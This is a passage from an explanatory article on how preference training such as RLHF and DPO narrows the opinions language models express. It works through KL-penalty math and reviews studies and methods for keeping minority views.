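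The narrowing increased at each stage of post-training in OLMo-2, a model family with published intermediate versions. The distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tuned Mistral model had no RLHF stage, according to its public description. By contrast, more pretraining on code left Qwen's distance about the same.

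The tuned models still had the information. GPT-4o, which collapsed to one answer when it sampled, could describe the requested distributions to within 0.05. On 100 of the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues had it answer as 100 different people defined by age, party and other traits, and the combined answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When they instead asked it once to estimate how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22.

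### Newer surveys of opinion range

The Pew questions cover only the United States and offer fixed answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday chatbot requests, such as a message from someone struggling with a loss. For each request, participants chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One reply might offer religious comfort and another secular comfort. The researchers then let 21 models answer the same requests freely and had GPT-4o classify the values in their replies.

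People within each country differed widely, while the models' English replies nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range that the models covered. Four samples from one model included a reply with traditional values 15% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably increase this rate, but asking for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt raised it to 60%.

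This finding matters for preference training because raters can choose only among the replies they see. If all the candidates are secular, the data contain no evidence that anyone wanted a religious one, and changing the divergence cannot add that preference to the reward. All four alignment methods that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested learned each set of values better when trained on the more varied candidates.

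In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions and placed models and people on the same ten scales, which cover values such as tradition and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from a shift in the models' average values. The models' range of values was often narrow too, but less consistently. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country. The researchers attribute the pattern to alignment training, although comparing models with people can't isolate that cause.

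Different models also seem to favour similar groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared ten models with participants in European surveys and found average agreement between 0.58 and 0.75. The gaps between social groups were similar for every model. The study used each model's majority answer, so it measured which views prevail but not how often the models give other answers.

The evidence that models all produce the same ideas is less certain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models were repeatedly asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a long tail of rarer comparisons. It also showed that 20% to 32%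 of answer pairs with different ideas pass the original paper's similarity threshold. The original paper's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison. Both papers also studied creative writing, where a rare metaphor is not the same as a minority opinion.

### How a 60/40 split becomes near-unanimity

Even if the candidates are varied and the raters are representative, training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct replies and 40% prefer replies with careful caveats.

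Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the base model gives both kinds of reply equally often, the target distribution under reverse KL favors the majority's preferred kind by a ratio of exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table adds forward KL, using the formula from the theory of the optimum.

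| Penalty | β | Direct | With caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Reverse KL | 0.192 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Forward KL | 0.97 | 60% | 40% |

At the same β, forward KL leaves the minority with six times the share that reverse KL does. However, the same β gives different amounts of regularization under the two divergences, and roughly doubling β under reverse KL gives the same result as forward KL. With only two answers, the average reward determines both shares, so any effect of changing the divergence can also be achieved by changing β.

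With more than two views, the divergences do differ. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about reducing income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. The next table shows the case where the base model gives all four equal probability and each policy's reward is the logarithm of its support, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to several options.

| Penalty | β | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
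|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | – | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Reverse KL | 0.326 | 93.6% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The last two rows have the same average reward and follow the pattern of the earlier three-answer example. Forward KL keeps more probability on the least popular policy, mostly by taking it from the second most popular one. Neither row is close to the survey results, which reverse KL would reproduce exactly at β = 1 and forward KL can't reproduce at any β.

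Developers rarely use a β of 1. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. One reason is that a reward model represents disagreements about quality and about values with the same kind of number. If 90% of raters prefer a correct answer and 10% prefer a wrong one, a β of 1 keeps the wrong answer in a tenth of the replies, just as it would preserve a minority opinion.

Raters sometimes disagree because they have no settled view on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions anyway. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons can't distinguish a population with two firm camps from one in which everybody wavers, because both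 can produce a 60/40 split.

### Separating variety from closeness to the base model

Slocum and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty for the exaggeration. Soft Preference Learning, their method from the experiments with preference data, gives the penalty's entropy term a weight α and its base-model term a weight β. (This α has nothing to do with the α-divergences.) If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is

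policy(y) ∝ base(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising α to 1 removes the exponent on p, so if the base model gives both answers equal probability, a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the replies. A biased base model still shifts this result. For example, if it gives the majority answer 90% and the minority answer 10%, then α = 1 and β = 0.1 produce a 65/35 split.

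The KL penalty is only partly to blame for the loss of minority viewpoints. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without any penalty, the optimal policy always gives the majority's answer, even when raters split 51/49. The KL penalty counteracts this, but a typical β is too small to prevent it.

Slocum and colleagues set β to 0.1 and varied α/β from 1 to 11. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature in all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, and in six of them it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. On hard grade-school math problems, a ratio of 1.1 raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 49% to 58%, but on medium ones it lowered the share from 85% to 81%.

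They tested opinions with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 60 political statements. Each model wrote 32 replies to each statement, and GPT-4o mini rated every reply from strong disagreement to strong agreement. At a ratio of 2, the replies varied more than ordinary DPO's and about as much as DPO's at temperature 1.4, with much less garbled text than at that temperature. They didn't compare the replies with a human population's answers. Incoherent replies can also widen the measured range. For example, GPT-4o mini rated one reply full of stray code as strong agreement.

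These models also did not come close to proportional representation. At β = 0.1 and a ratio of 2, the formula turns a 60/40 split into 88/12, about what forward KL gives at the same β. An exact match requires a ratio of 10, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines before the ratio gets that high. They suggest that noise in the preference data is one cause, since exaggerating the majority cancels out random errors, as a vote does. In the HH dataset they used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time.

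Xiao and colleagues go further by removing the base model from the objective. Their method, preference matching, maximizes the reward plus −log policy(y), whose average is the policy's entropy. By the same reasoning as for the reverse KL target, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the preference distribution that the reward model represents. Preference matching corresponds to Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.

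Taken literally, that target would make a model produce mostly gibberish. Nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens are gibberish, and a single sensible reply would need a reward more than 1,000 points higher to outweigh them. In ordinary RLHF, the base model keeps gibberish rare. Xiao and colleagues instead restrict the matching to texts that resemble natural language.

They tested this version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta. The KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. This is a real improvement, but both policies are still far from matching those preferences. The divergence also only measures agreement with the reward model, which may misrepresent the raters, and the raters may not represent anyone else.

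### Separate rewards for separate groups

If developers know which raters belong to which group, they don't need to average the groups' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) learns a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. Small groups provide little data, so their rewards are hard to learn. SharedRep-RLHF (2025) addresses this by learning features the groups share.

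The paper tested both methods on film reviews while reducing the minority's share of the data from 20% to 1%. The minority's average reward fell by 12.3% under MaxMin-RLHF and by 5.5% under the new method. At 1%, the new method scored 0.687, 16.5% higher than MaxMin-RLHF. These experiments measured how well the replies satisfied the minority, not how often its view appeared, so a policy could score well by finding replies that both groups like.

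### Training on the distribution itself

Another approach is to skip the reward and train on many people's answers to the same question. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. Because the order is random, the model's best prediction for the first answer is to give each possible answer its true probability. Given a few answers from one person, it can adjust its prediction of the next.

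The researchers trained three base models for one pass over the data and tested them on sources not in the training set. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) from people's answers to GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
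| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model in ten of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in ten, and worse in one. The base models' scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, the base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

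Spectrum Tuning is a forward KL fit, like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the training data make a large difference. When the researchers used the same method on questions with a single right answer, the average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the Spectrum data. When they applied the full training to instruction-tuned models, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, as low as when training started from the base model. A model that has collapsed to one answer can evidently recover a range of answers with fairly little training.

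*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with tests of four models, of two to four billion parameters, on three American and international surveys. Three models initially gave answers that were far too concentrated. After training on about 3,000 examples of human answers, all of them came within 10% of the correct spread on every survey, using a measure based on how often two answers match. As with entropy, a correct spread doesn't guarantee that each view has the right share.

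The main drawback of Spectrum Tuning is that its models are less useful as assistants. They did about as well as their base models on general tests but worse than the instruction-tuned versions, and they often missed requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether one model can both be a good assistant and answer as a representative sample of the public would.

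### Choosing what to represent

Matching a population makes sense when many replies together represent many people, as in a simulated survey. It is less helpful to someone who asks one question and gets one reply. If a model expresses a view in 10% of its replies, nine in ten of these users never see it, and the rest may see no other view. Santurkar and colleagues add that an exact match would reproduce the public's prejudices. A model also shouldn't give a false answer to a factual question 10% of the time just because 10% of people believe it.

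*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that which population to match depends on what raters are for. If they provide evidence, for example about what could cause harm, a wide range of raters matters more than correct proportions. If they have authority to decide how a model should behave, they resemble a small legislature, and proportional representation is a matter of fairness.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) distinguishes matching a distribution from two other aims, "steerable" and "Overton" alignment. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when a user asks. An Overton reply presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. For most direct questions about contested issues, this is more suitable than a random draw from public opinion. However, someone must still decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and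 the Overton approach doesn't work for requests that need one choice, such as a story with a particular moral outlook.

Multiple-choice surveys can't detect an Overton reply, and open-ended tests can misclassify one. On the Political Compass statement that class divides people more than nationality, the ordinary DPO model discussed both kinds of division at length, and the judge recorded its reply as disagreement. Divergences don't identify such replies either. Suppose a base model writes a balanced overview 20% of the time and one-sided replies otherwise. A policy that always writes the overview presents every view each time, yet its reverse KL from the base model is 1.6 nats and its forward KL is infinite.

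A penalty for moving away from the base model is therefore useful only to someone who wants the base model's proportions. Those proportions depend on who wrote the pretraining text and, in multiple-choice surveys, partly on the order of the options. Xiao and colleagues prove that a KL penalty passes the base model's bias on to the policy even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove that bias.

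Suppose people divide 60/40 on a question but the base model's replies divide 90/10 in the same direction. At β = 1, the target is about 93/7 under both forward and reverse KL. A stronger penalty moves the target towards 90/10, and a weaker one moves it closer to unanimity. With either KL, no penalty strength raises the minority's share to 40%, because the reward favours the majority and the penalty pulls the target only as far as the base model's 10%.
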